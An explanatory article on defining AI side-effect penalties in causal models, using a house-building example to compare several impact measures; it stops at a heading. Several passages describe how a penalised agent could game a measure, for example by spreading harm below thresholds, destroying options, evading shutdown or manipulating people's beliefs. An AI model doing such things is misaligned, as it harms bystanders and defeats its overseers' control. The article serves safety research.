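# Measuring an agent's impact in a dynamic Bayesian network: attempts to define side effects in a causal model

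## Causal models over time and the idea of a low-impact agent

In AI safety, an impact measure is a function that takes an agent's course of action and returns a number for how much it changes the world. Researchers proposed such measures to restrain powerful AI systems. An agent penalized for every change beyond the one its operators wanted has a reason to do its task with little disturbance and then stop. Side effects are, informally, changes that the agent causes but its operators did not ask for. This idea has proved hard to define exactly, and no definition is generally accepted. Many attempts start from a causal model of the world over time, typically a dynamic Bayesian network, because such a model already represents which things depend on which.

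### Why "change little" looked easier than "do no harm"

In *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) borrows a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. He replaces the broom with a robot that maximises the expected value of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The robot's function gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The human who gives the order uses the same two scores, but also −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". The missing scores would hardly matter if the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty. They matter once it has many ways of filling it, because its function doesn't penalise the ones that flood the workshop. The robot also never has a reason to stop pouring, because a 99.99 per cent chance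 of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9 per cent chance.

The obvious fix is to add the missing prohibitions to the agent's goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe where that leads. Killing a patient and destroying every cell in her body would strictly rid her of cancer, so the designers add a clause against killing. As the AI grows more powerful, they need more clauses, against imprisoning people or reducing their happiness or freedom. Each clause covers a harm that somebody thought of, but a more capable system has more options that nobody thought of. Tests have the same problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, points out that one could trivially train an agent to avoid the particular side effects in the test. That would be poor evidence that the agent avoids other side effects, which are too numerous to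 list.

Another common example is an order to paint every car pink. An AI could carry it out with self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after every car is pink, and a designer who remembered to forbid floods and deaths might well have forgotten nanomachines. A low-impact agent would avoid the plan anyway, since runaway replication is an enormous change whether or not anyone considers it bad. The central hope is that, although which outcomes are bad depends on the full complexity of human values, the amount of change might have a simple core that a designer could write down or a system could learn. A penalty on change is also a safer default than a list of forbidden harms, because it discourages any change that nobody has exempted, including harms the list would have missed.

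In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the subject, Naiff and Goel (2023) give much the same reason for interest in it, which is that low impact may be an easier objective to instil than the full range of human values. Their example is an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate "and do nothing else". Only a very powerful system could make the strawberries, and the low-impact objective is supposed to keep it from doing anything else. They are less sure that the idea stays simple. People would never notice or mind nearly all physical changes, so a usable measure has to reflect which changes matter to them, and that means specifying some human values after all.

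No one wants an agent that changes only the one variable in its instructions, either. The owners of the pink cars should be able to see that their cars are pink. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a system that has to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not tear down nearby houses for materials. But the family's life ought to improve once it has a home, and that improvement is a large effect, perhaps larger than the house itself. Effects like this, which are causally downstream of achieving the task, are called follow-on effects. A designer can penalize destroying the neighbours' houses for any one task, but Taylor and colleagues want a general approach because designers cannot always foresee which penalties they will need.

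### The penalty form

Most proposals fit one formula, which Armstrong and Levinstein write as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the utility function for the task, R is the measured impact, and μ is a positive number that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The agent maximises the expected value of U. Yudkowsky's cauldron slide shows the special case μ = 1, where the robot gets 1 minus the impact if the cauldron is full and 0 minus the impact if it is empty.

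Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the agent can easily approach, while R has no upper bound, because an agent with an unbounded u could always accept a huge penalty in exchange for a still larger gain. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has R = 0. Then no plan with μR above 1 can beat doing nothing, however well it performs the task. The bound on u also gives the agent a reason to stop pouring. Raising the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds 0.0009 to the expected utility, so the extra buckets are worth pouring only if they add less than 0.0009 to μR.

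The form has weaknesses even before R is defined. μ has no natural value. If it is too small, the penalty makes no difference, and if it is too large, the agent's best plan is to do nothing. Leaving R unbounded is also risky, because a tiny probability of an enormous R can dominate the expectation, and the agent would then spend its effort making tiny probabilities even smaller.

These are questions of tuning, but the hard part is defining R itself. Naiff and Goel divide this into choosing a baseline to compare the world with, measuring the distance from it, and building a world model that predicts what each action leads to. The choice of baseline turns out to be a problem of its own. *SafeLife 1.0* uses a heuristic baseline and distance, and notes that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and of moral responsibility. Causal models could provide the theory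 of causality. *AI Alignment* is the transcript of the Stanford talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Its first attempt at a definition supposes that the agent's model of the world looks "something like a dynamic Bayes net".

### Bayesian networks, static and dynamic

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. The nodes of the graph are random variables. Arrows connect some of them, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. For each variable, a table or formula specifies the probability of each value given the values of its parents.

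The missing arrows carry as much content as the ones present. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, states the condition exactly: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that is not among its descendants. It follows that the probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

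A full probability table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers, but if the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, 19 numbers are enough.

A dynamic Bayesian network does this for a system that changes over time. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, builds it from two pieces. One is an ordinary network for the first moment. The other is a two-slice network, which shows how the variables at one time step depend on those at the step before and possibly on each other. If Zₜ stands for all the variables at time t, and Zₜⁱ for the i-th of them, the two-slice network gives

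P(Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ P(Zₜⁱ | parents of Zₜⁱ).

To model a hundred steps, one "unrolls" the network by placing ninety-nine copies of the second slice after the first and multiplying all the factors together. Because the copies share the same probabilities, a finite table can describe a process of any length. Murphy cautions that "dynamic" refers to the system, while the graph itself stays the same from step to step. A network can also take a control signal from outside at each step, which is the natural way to represent an agent's action.

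Kungurtsev, Idlahcen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Dynamic Bayesian Networks from Data*, also allow a variable to depend on its own values several steps back, or on fixed background facts, provided that the arrows within a single time step form no cycle. The uses they report include modelling delays across 34,000 aircraft operations at Madrid's airport and the changing health of leukaemia patients.

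So far the arrows only encode independence. Beretta points out that for any joint distribution of two correlated variables X and Y, one can build a model with an arrow from X to Y that reproduces it, and another with an arrow from Y to X. We therefore can't choose between these models by collecting more data of the same sort. Reading an arrow as "directly influences" is an additional assumption about the world. Impact measures need this assumption because they measure what the agent's action brings about, so from here on the arrows are causal.

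### A house, a neighbour and the weather

A small network makes it easier to compare definitions. The one below is an invention for this text, numbers included, with a story adapted from the house-building case of Taylor and colleagues. An agent has one decision to make, A, with four options:

- ∅: do nothing. This is the null action.
- b: build a house for the family with bought timber.
- s: build it with timber stripped from a neighbour's house.
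- l: build it as in b, then lock the family out.

Four variables, each 0 or 1, describe the next time step. H is 1 if the new house exists, N is 1 if the neighbour's house is standing, F is 1 if the family has somewhere to live, and W describes the weather, such as whether it rains. Arrows run from A to all four variables and from H to F.

| Action | P(H=1) | P(N=1) | P(F=1) | P(W=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
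| ∅ (nothing) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b (bought timber) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| s (stripped timber) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| l (build, then lock out) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The neighbour's house has a 1% chance of coming down on its own, for instance in a fire. The family has a 10% chance of finding a home without help, and a new house raises this to 90% unless the agent locks the door. A fair coin toss determines the weather, and any action by the agent causes a new toss. This is a crude model of chaos, in which even the slightest disturbance of the air eventually leads to different weather.

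Most people could easily sort the actions. Option b is what the family's friends intended. Option s has an obvious side effect, the loss of the neighbour's house. Option l defeats the purpose of building, and it is included because Taylor and colleagues feared that one kind of impact penalty would reward it. Nobody would hold the builder responsible for the weather. A definition of impact should roughly match these judgments.

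The factorisation for the example is

P(H, N, F, W | A) = P(H | A) × P(N | A) × P(F | H, A) × P(W | A).

So under b, the chance that the neighbour's house stands and the family has a home is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Listing the probability of every combination separately would take 15 numbers per action, or 60 in all, while the network needs only 20. To run the example for longer, one would repeat the slice and add an arrow from each variable to its later copy where the past matters, since a house that stands today usually still stands tomorrow.

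### Seeing and doing

An intervention, written do(X=x), forces the variable X to take the value x. It removes the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the product formula, this means deleting the factor for X given its parents and fixing X at x wherever it appears as a parent of another variable. The resulting distribution over the other variables is the interventional distribution.

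Suppose a passer-by knows the table but not what the agent chose, and thinks the four actions equally likely. The passer-by then sees that the neighbour's house is gone. Conditioning on N = 0 raises the probability of s from 0.25 to 1/1.03, or about 0.97, and the probability that a new house exists from 0.75 to 1.02/1.03, or about 0.99. Now suppose instead that a bulldozer driver with no connection to the agent flattens the neighbour's house. This is the intervention do(N=0), which gives no evidence about the agent's action, so the probability of a new house remains 0.75.

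An agent that weighs its options is in the bulldozer driver's position with respect to A. It asks what follows from do(A=b) or do(A=s), and each row of the table summarizes one such interventional distribution. In this network, conditioning on A would give the same rows, but only because A has no parents. If the agent built only when the forecast was dry, building would be correlated with dry weather without causing it, and a measure based on conditional probabilities would count the weather as part of the agent's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probabilities for simplicity. They note in passing that a counterfactual supposition may be preferable if one cares about the causal consequences of the AI's activity and not about what that activity is evidence for.

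Two refinements matter over longer periods. First, an agent that acts at every step has a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. One can also intervene on the policy, by replacing the whole factor for the action instead of fixing its value. "Doing nothing" for a year is an intervention on every copy of A. Second, an arrow from one variable to another does not guarantee an overall effect. Beretta gives a three-variable case in which X₁ raises X₃ directly and lowers it by the same amount through X₂. Forcing X₁ up leaves X₃ unchanged on average, although the graph has two routes from X₁ to X₃.

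### What would have happened in the same case

An interventional distribution describes what an action tends to do, but it does not determine what the action did on a particular occasion. In Beretta's example, a drug makes nine patients in ten well and the tenth ill, and each would have had the opposite outcome without it. The drug is clearly good on average, but it harms the tenth patient. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes two treatments with the same average causal effect. The probability that a patient does badly but would have done well untreated is zero under the first treatment and 0.1 under the second, a difference that comparing the averages cannot reveal. The paper's measure of harm compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which has the same role as ∅ in an impact measure.

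A statement about the same case under another action concerns a counterfactual outcome, and it calls for a richer model. In a structural causal model each variable has an equation in place of a probability table:

X := f(parents of X, U).

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left. The function f is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise term U, which stands for everything outside the model that affects X. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the actual and hypothetical worlds as running in parallel and sharing the same noise terms, and adds that counterfactual questions generally have no answer without these terms.

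The calculation has three steps. The first, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls abduction, is to infer the values of the noise terms, or at least their probabilities, from what actually happened. The second is to replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, and the third is to run the equations again with the inferred noise. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) applies these steps to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose next state depends only on its present state and action. In that paper, an interventional distribution draws the noise from its original probabilities, while a counterfactual distribution draws it from probabilities revised to reflect what happened.

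For the house, let U_N and U_F be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let V₀ and V₁ be two independent fair coins. These equations reproduce the table:

- H := 1 if A is b, s or l, and 0 if A is ∅.
- N := 0 if A is s; otherwise 1 if U_N is at most 0.99, and 0 if not.
- F := 1 if U_F is at most q, and 0 if not, where q is 0.9 when H = 1 and A is not l, and 0.1 in all other cases.
- W := V₀ if A is ∅, and V₁ otherwise.

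Suppose the agent chose b and it rained. The rain shows that V₁ = 1 but gives no information about V₀, so the probability that it would have rained if the agent had done nothing is 1/2. Although W has the same interventional distribution under ∅ and b, the agent's action may well have changed the weather on any given day.

The family example shows how much a counterfactual depends on the way the noise is modelled. Suppose the agent chose b and the family still ended up without a home. In the equations above, this means that U_F was greater than 0.9, so the family would certainly have had no home under ∅ either. But we could also give F two separate random numbers, one for the cases with q = 0.9 and another for those with q = 0.1. The family would then have had a one-in-ten chance of a home if the agent had done nothing. Both models produce the same table, so the table gives no reason to prefer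 one over the other. A single number is more natural here because whatever makes a family hard to house, such as debts or a lack of relatives, is there whether or not the agent builds.

That freedom exists for any Markov decision process. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) relies on the fact that some noise terms and some function will always reproduce the process's transition probabilities. This fact does not single out one model, and experiments cannot do so either, because nobody can run the same case twice under two different actions. A designer who wants R to depend on counterfactual outcomes therefore has to assume the noise terms.

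## Counting affected variables and measuring the strength of causal links

The simplest candidate for R uses only the graph, without noise terms or probabilities. It measures an action's impact by counting the variables the action causally affects, which are the descendants of A. In the house network H, N, F and W all descend from A, so b, s and l each score 4. We can give ∅ a score of 0 by stipulation. That makes the agent more reluctant to build at all, but every way of building still incurs the same penalty of 4μ, so the agent strips the neighbour's house if bought timber costs anything. Unrolling the network over more time steps raises all three scores equally.

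Yudkowsky objects that the same tie would occur in an example of any size. Twitching a thumb moves some atoms, which very slightly shifts their gravitational pull, and the disturbance eventually reaches atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Every act affects every particle in its future, even if only infinitesimally, so every act gets the same maximal score. Because this saturated penalty is the same for every act, the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

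He also warns that this flaw might not appear until after testing. Suppose an early version of the agent has a coarse model in which buying timber has no arrow to the neighbour's house. In that model b affects only H and F, while s affects H, F and N, so the count ranks them correctly and the agent passes its tests. Later it learns that delivery lorries shake the neighbour's foundations by a few microns and that any movement stirs the air. Once it adds the missing arrows to its model, every plan scores 4 and the unchanged penalty no longer restrains it. This happens only because the agent has become better informed, perhaps at the point where it is also too capable for its operators to switch off.

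An obvious repair is to count a variable only if the action shifts its probability by more than 0.05 compared with ∅. Then b scores 2 (for H and F), s scores 3, and microns and distant atoms no longer count. Option l scores only 1, because a family locked out of its new house is as likely to be homeless as before. This low score already suggests a problem with the measure.

A threshold also gives the agent a reason to split a large change into small ones. Suppose it can take a few beams from each of 100 houses, raising each one's chance of collapse by one percentage point. On average one extra house falls down, about as many as under s, but no house crosses the threshold, so the plan scores 2, the same as buying the timber. If the agent instead raises the chance by four points in each of 1,000 houses, the expected loss is 40 houses and the score is still 2. Lowering the threshold makes the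 agent spread the harm more thinly, and at zero the measure saturates again. Also, once a variable has crossed the threshold, changing it further doesn't raise the score, so the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid flattening a house it has already damaged.

### Information flow

Both faults come from treating influence as a yes-or-no matter. Information theory offers graded measures. The entropy of a variable is its uncertainty in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for something certain. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in the uncertainty about Y on learning X. As it stands it only measures correlation, so Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced observing X with setting it. Their information flow is

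I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

The fraction compares the distribution of Y after one intervention with its average over all interventions, weighted by how often X takes each value.

When variables change over time, a measure based on observing them can completely miss an influence that setting them would reveal. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) repeats an example from Ay and Polani in which two variables, X and Y, copy each other at every step. Transfer entropy, an older measure, is how much the past of X helps to predict Y once the past of Y is known. It is zero here because Y's own past already predicts Y perfectly, even though X fully determines Y's next value.

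For the house network, we need probabilities for the agent's choice, so we assume, as the passer-by did, that the four options are equally likely. The neighbour's house then stands with an average probability of 0.7425, which gives an uncertainty of 0.823 bits. Knowing the intervention reduces this to 0.061 bits on average, so the flow from A to N is 0.76 bits. The flow from A to H is 0.81 bits, and the flow from A to F is 0.53 bits. Because the chance of rain is one half under every action, the flow to W is exactly zero, which is already an improvement on counting affected variables.

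But this number describes the decision A as a whole, whereas a penalty has to distinguish b from s. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lottery. Winning has a large effect on what a person spends, but the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero, because it cannot exceed the entropy of winning, and hardly anyone wins. The flow is also small for an agent that rarely does harm. If it strips the neighbour's house one time in a thousand, the flow to N falls from 0.76 to 0.007 bits. Worse, an agent that is certain to choose s has a flow of zero to every variable, because a constant carries no information. A penalty on this quantity would therefore reward an agent for being predictable, regardless of what it did.

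A designer could instead fix the probabilities in advance. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) does this explicitly for a related measure, which takes as an input an "intervention protocol", a stated distribution over the settings of X. But with the protocol fixed, the flow from A no longer depends on what the agent does, so it cannot influence which action the agent chooses.

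Information flow can be zero even when one variable influences another. Janzing and colleagues use the example of an exclusive-or, which works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. If the far switch is equally likely to be up or down, the lamp has an even chance of being lit whatever you do with yours. The flow from your switch to the lamp is therefore zero, though every flip changes the lamp. Ay and Polani have a conditional version that holds the far switch fixed by intervention, and it correctly gives 1 bit for independent switches. But if you always copy the far switch, fixing that switch also fixes yours, and the conditional flow is zero too, even though the lamp is always dark because you copy.

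*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions measures of this type more generally because they depend on disturbing the system, which makes it unclear how well they describe the undisturbed system. This doubt has less force for A, since an agent does set its own action, but it applies to every other variable that the calculation holds fixed.

### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues measure arrows instead of variables. They think of the arrow from X to Y as a wire. To find its strength they cut it and feed the loose end with a random value, drawn from X's overall distribution but independent of everything else. The causal strength is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution before and after the cut:

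C = D(P ‖ P_cut) = Σ P log₂(P / P_cut).

An arrow's strength is zero when cutting it makes no difference. For example, suppose a vaccine often fails in the elderly, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from "wants the vaccine" to "becomes infected" corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, and the arrow's strength measures how much the pattern of infections would change.

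In the staircase case with copying, the arrow from your switch to the lamp has a strength of 1 bit (if the far switch is up half the time), although both versions of information flow were zero. Similarly, in the house network, A determines H, so anyone who knows the action learns nothing more about the family from seeing the house. But cutting the arrow from H to F would raise the family's chance of a home after ∅ from 10 to 70 per cent, because the loose end would carry the value "house exists" three times in four. The strength of that arrow is 0.37 bits. N has no parent other than A, so the strength of the arrow from A to N equals the information flow, 0.76 bits.

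The strength of several causal links together is not always the sum of their individual strengths. If three messengers carry the same order to a demolition crew that follows the majority, cutting any one messenger's link changes nothing, so each link has strength zero. Together, the three links have a strength of 1 bit if the order is equally likely to be yes or no. Janzing and colleagues derive this from error-correcting codes and conclude that one must consider cutting many links at once. An impact measure that checked links one at a time would miss any harm that would still occur if any single link were cut.

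Schamberg and colleagues object that causal strength stays positive even when the effects along two routes cancel, as they do in Beretta's three-variable case. Their example is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it just as much by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. A doctor would want the measure to be zero in this case. For side effects, a positive value may be an advantage. In option l, the lock cancels the help that the new house gives, but causal strength still counts the lock's effect.

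To compare actions, we can split the average into one contribution per action. The table adds up the contributions for all four arrows out of A. In the last column, the agent strips the neighbour's house 97 per cent of the time and takes each of the other options 1 per cent of the time.

| Action | Variables affected | Variables shifted by more than 0.05 | Causal strength, equal odds (bits) | Causal strength, habitual stripper (bits) |
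|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 2.36 | 11.59 |
| b (bought timber) | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 4.96 |
| s (stripped timber) | 4 | 3 | 2.54 | 0.06 |
| l (build, then lock out) | 4 | 1 | 1.92 | 7.39 |

With equal odds, the three ways of building come out in the right order only by luck: bought timber is best, locking the family out is worse, and stripping the neighbour's house is worst. Doing nothing scores more than twice as much as b because three of the four options build something, which makes inaction unusual. If the agent habitually strips the neighbour's house, s drops from the highest score in the table to the lowest, and leaving the neighbour alone becomes the high-impact choice. Causal strength compares an action with the mixture of things the agent tends to do, but an agent's bad habits should not set the standard for measuring its impact. Janzing and colleagues designed causal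 strength to tell strong arrows from weak ones, and they say explicitly that their goal is not to study one particular switch from a reference value to another.

### Empowerment

Another way to remove the dependence on habits is to consider the most influence an agent could have. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from a causal Bayesian network unrolled over time, with nodes for the agent's actions, its sensors, its memory and its surroundings. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings:

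E = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ ; Sₜ₊₁),

where the actions are interventions and the maximum runs over all ways of distributing them. Later work often puts the future state of the world in place of the sensor readings. Actions can also be sequences of n steps. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. In a grid where it can stay put or move in four directions, one step from an open square reaches five squares, or 2.32 bits, and an agent walled in on all sides has 0 bits. In the house network the empowerment of A is about 1.76 bits. Four perfectly distinguishable actions would give 2, but b and l differ only in the family's chances, which are partly random.

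Researchers mostly design agents to maximise empowerment. Such an agent avoids walls and picks up keys without any reward for doing so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers penalising empowerment instead, because we may want an agent to stay out of positions where it could easily cause side effects, as well as to refrain from causing them. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics, even if it does not intend to use the water there.

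They then found three faults in the idea. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how much depends on that control. A button that can cut the power to a million homes has two settings, so it adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. Conversely, if someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent's actions can all be read from the future state of the world, so its empowerment is maximal even if it has affected only the notepad. An agent with this penalty may also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

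Causal strength handles the button better when the diagram has an arrow from the button to each home. If the button is equally likely to be on or off, the million arrows have a joint strength of a million bits, a pattern Janzing and colleagues describe as broadcasting. But if the designer draws a substation between the button and the homes, the arrow from the button has a strength of 1 bit again, and the million bits lie on the arrows that leave the substation. The agent's score therefore depends on how detailed the diagram is.

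The vase problem appears in the house network once the agent has another turn. Ignoring fires, suppose the agent can use this turn to pull down any or all of the houses still standing. After ∅, only the neighbour's house is standing, so there are two possible outcomes and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. After b, there are two houses and four possible outcomes, so empowerment is 2 bits. After s, only the new house is standing, so empowerment is 1 bit. A penalty on empowerment therefore favours s over b, because destroying the neighbour's house leaves one fewer house for the agent to pull down.

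Penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline would miss some side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) both consider this penalty and reject it for that reason. Option s, for example, leaves the neighbour without a house but gets no penalty, because the agent has exactly as much empowerment as if it had done nothing. Rewarding high empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but the 2018 paper points out that it would also encourage the agent to interfere, by stopping other people's actions or natural events from closing off its options.

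Another problem is that empowerment depends on the time horizon, an arbitrary number of steps chosen by the designer. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which proposes penalising changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, empowerment can jump when this number changes. For example, a lever that takes ten steps to work adds nothing to nine-step empowerment but may add a whole bit to ten-step empowerment.

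### Influence an agent could have and influence it exerts

Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as the factual influence and channel capacity as the potential influence, and the two can differ greatly. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent could choose the remaining action half the time.

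Bounding an agent's potential influence is stricter than bounding the influence it exerts, since it cannot exert more than its capacity. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that respond to observations as they act. But a penalty on potential influence treats an agent that holds a dangerous tool without using it the same as one that uses it. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep an AI system weak, but it doesn't measure side effects, which are things an agent has actually brought about. The factual measures don't capture side effects either, because they record how much outcomes vary with the agent's choices, and there is no such variation when an agent is certain to demolish something.

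In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of nobody who had used a metric like empowerment to stop a system from optimising too hard. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical study of idealised agents with unlimited computing power, gives a reason to try: it finds that pursuing high empowerment often shows up as power-seeking. Yet recent work on empowerment and safety has mostly aimed to protect humans' power. Other work measures causal influence without trying to limit it. In *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, Kayaalp and Sayed (2023) calculate how much holding one person's opinion fixed changes everyone else's over time, in order to find influential accounts.

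*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) drops channel capacity, which is hard to compute, and measures a person's power by the range of goals they could attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much these two measures can differ. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may choose an interface with a great many controls over things nobody cares about over one that would let the person attain every goal they might have. In simulations of random environments, a measure based on attaining goals and the information-theoretic measures picked the same best state about half the time. Amodei and colleagues found the same fault with the notepad, but here it affects the measure of a person's empowerment instead of an agent's. Fixing it requires a list of candidate goals, and so some information about what people might want.

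Protecting human power also does not limit the AI's own influence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a system with this objective might manipulate people's beliefs, widen the gap in power between itself and individual humans, and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it.

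## Comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing

A simpler idea than causal strength is to compare the agent's behaviour with only one alternative, the null action ∅. R is then the distance between the probability distributions of some chosen variables under the agent's policy and under ∅. Doing nothing therefore has R = 0, and the agent's habits no longer matter.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a LessWrong forum post asking readers for mathematical help, Armstrong (2012) arrived at this comparison by considering how much an AI's goal matters to the future. If a superintelligent AI wants to fill the universe with paper clips, that goal is the most important fact about the future, and who wins the next election hardly matters. Armstrong reasoned that, conversely, if an AI has little impact, its goal should be a fairly unimportant fact, and the world should look much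 as it would have without the AI.

### A switch left to chance

Armstrong defined the world "without the AI" using a random event, X. A "master" AI writes the source code for a second AI, the "disciple", and sends it down a wire. The code usually arrives (X = 1), but occasionally noise erases it (X = 0) and the disciple never runs. In 2015 Armstrong and Levinstein simplified this to a single AI whose starting signal passes through an unstable gas. X now means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that the gas blocks it. The designers can make X almost certain, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, but ¬X must remain possible or the probabilities given ¬X would be undefined.

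In a causal network, X is a node with no parents and an arrow into A, and A is ∅ if the signal fails. As long as X affects the world only through A, conditioning on the signal's failure gives the same probabilities as the intervention do(A=∅), so the causal comparison can be made using ordinary conditional probabilities.

In practice X has other effects. If operators press the switch and nothing happens, they will probably suspect a fault and press it again, so the world given ¬X may soon contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this difficulty in a footnote. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that people outside can't see whether it has started and will react only to what it does. Taylor and colleagues restate the scheme without the switch, comparing the distribution of a summary variable V under a policy π with its distribution under a null policy ∅.

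### Twenty billion questions

Comparing the probabilities of complete descriptions of the world with and without the AI running is the obvious way to measure its impact, but it fails because each description either includes a running AI or doesn't. One of the description's two probabilities is therefore zero or very close to it, and the two distributions barely overlap even if the AI does nothing of consequence.

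Armstrong's remedy was coarse graining, which treats worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of measurements. The 2012 version, which Armstrong called "twenty (million) questions", included every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through each city and the pesticides used on strawberries. By 2015 the number had grown to twenty billion, with examples such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

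These variables are included because an AI could hardly gain great power without affecting some of them, though most don't matter in themselves. Each added variable is another constraint the AI has to satisfy at the same time as the others. The definitions can be rough. For example, "the Shanghai closing figure" might just be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, though a whole country's consumption would be acceptable. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before that point.

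For a list V of such variables, they propose

R = max over v of |P(V=v | X) − P(V=v | ¬X)|,

where v runs over all combinations of values. Taken literally, the formula works badly even in the house network. After ∅ the likeliest combinations have no new house, the neighbour's house standing and the family homeless, with rain or without, and each has a probability of 0.4455. After any kind of building their probability is zero. R comes to 0.4455 for b and l and 0.45 for s, which is hardly a difference. Adding an unrelated coin toss to the list halves all three scores, and thirty coins bring them below a billionth. A list of billions of uncertain variables would therefore make R practically zero for every plan. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one possibility and say that "softer" versions might work too.

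### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, where an event can be any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, and irrelevant coins don't affect it. For a yes-or-no variable, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". But for the joint distribution of the four variables in the house network, it is 1 for each of b, s and l, because a new house always exists after each of them and never after ∅. Armstrong and Levinstein reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is infinite in both directions in the same situation.

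Taylor and colleagues suggest the earth mover's distance. Think of P as heaps of earth and Q as the heaps one wants instead. The distance is the cost of the cheapest way to shift the earth, with each load costing its weight times how far it travels:

EMD(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y).

Here γ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y to turn P into Q, and d(x, y) is the distance between the two outcomes. Suppose a share price is certain to be 100 under ∅. The total variation is 1 whether the agent makes the price 101 or 0, but the earth mover's distance is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

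In the house network, let d be the number of variables on which two outcomes differ. The four variables are independent for any given action, so the earth mover's distance is just the sum of the separate differences in probability:

R(a) = Σᵢ |P(Vᵢ=1 | do(A=a)) − P(Vᵢ=1 | do(A=∅))|.

| Action | New house (H) | Neighbour's house (N) | Family housed (F) | Weather (W) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
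| ∅ (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (bought timber) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| s (stripped timber) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.79 |
| l (build, then lock out) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

This comparison gives better results than anything in the previous table. Stripping the neighbour's house scores worst by far. The weather adds nothing to the score, since a new coin toss has the same odds as the old one. Whether that is right depends on whether impact means changed probabilities or changed outcomes. Small harms spread over many houses add up instead of each falling below a threshold. The result in the last row is a problem.

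### The locked-out family

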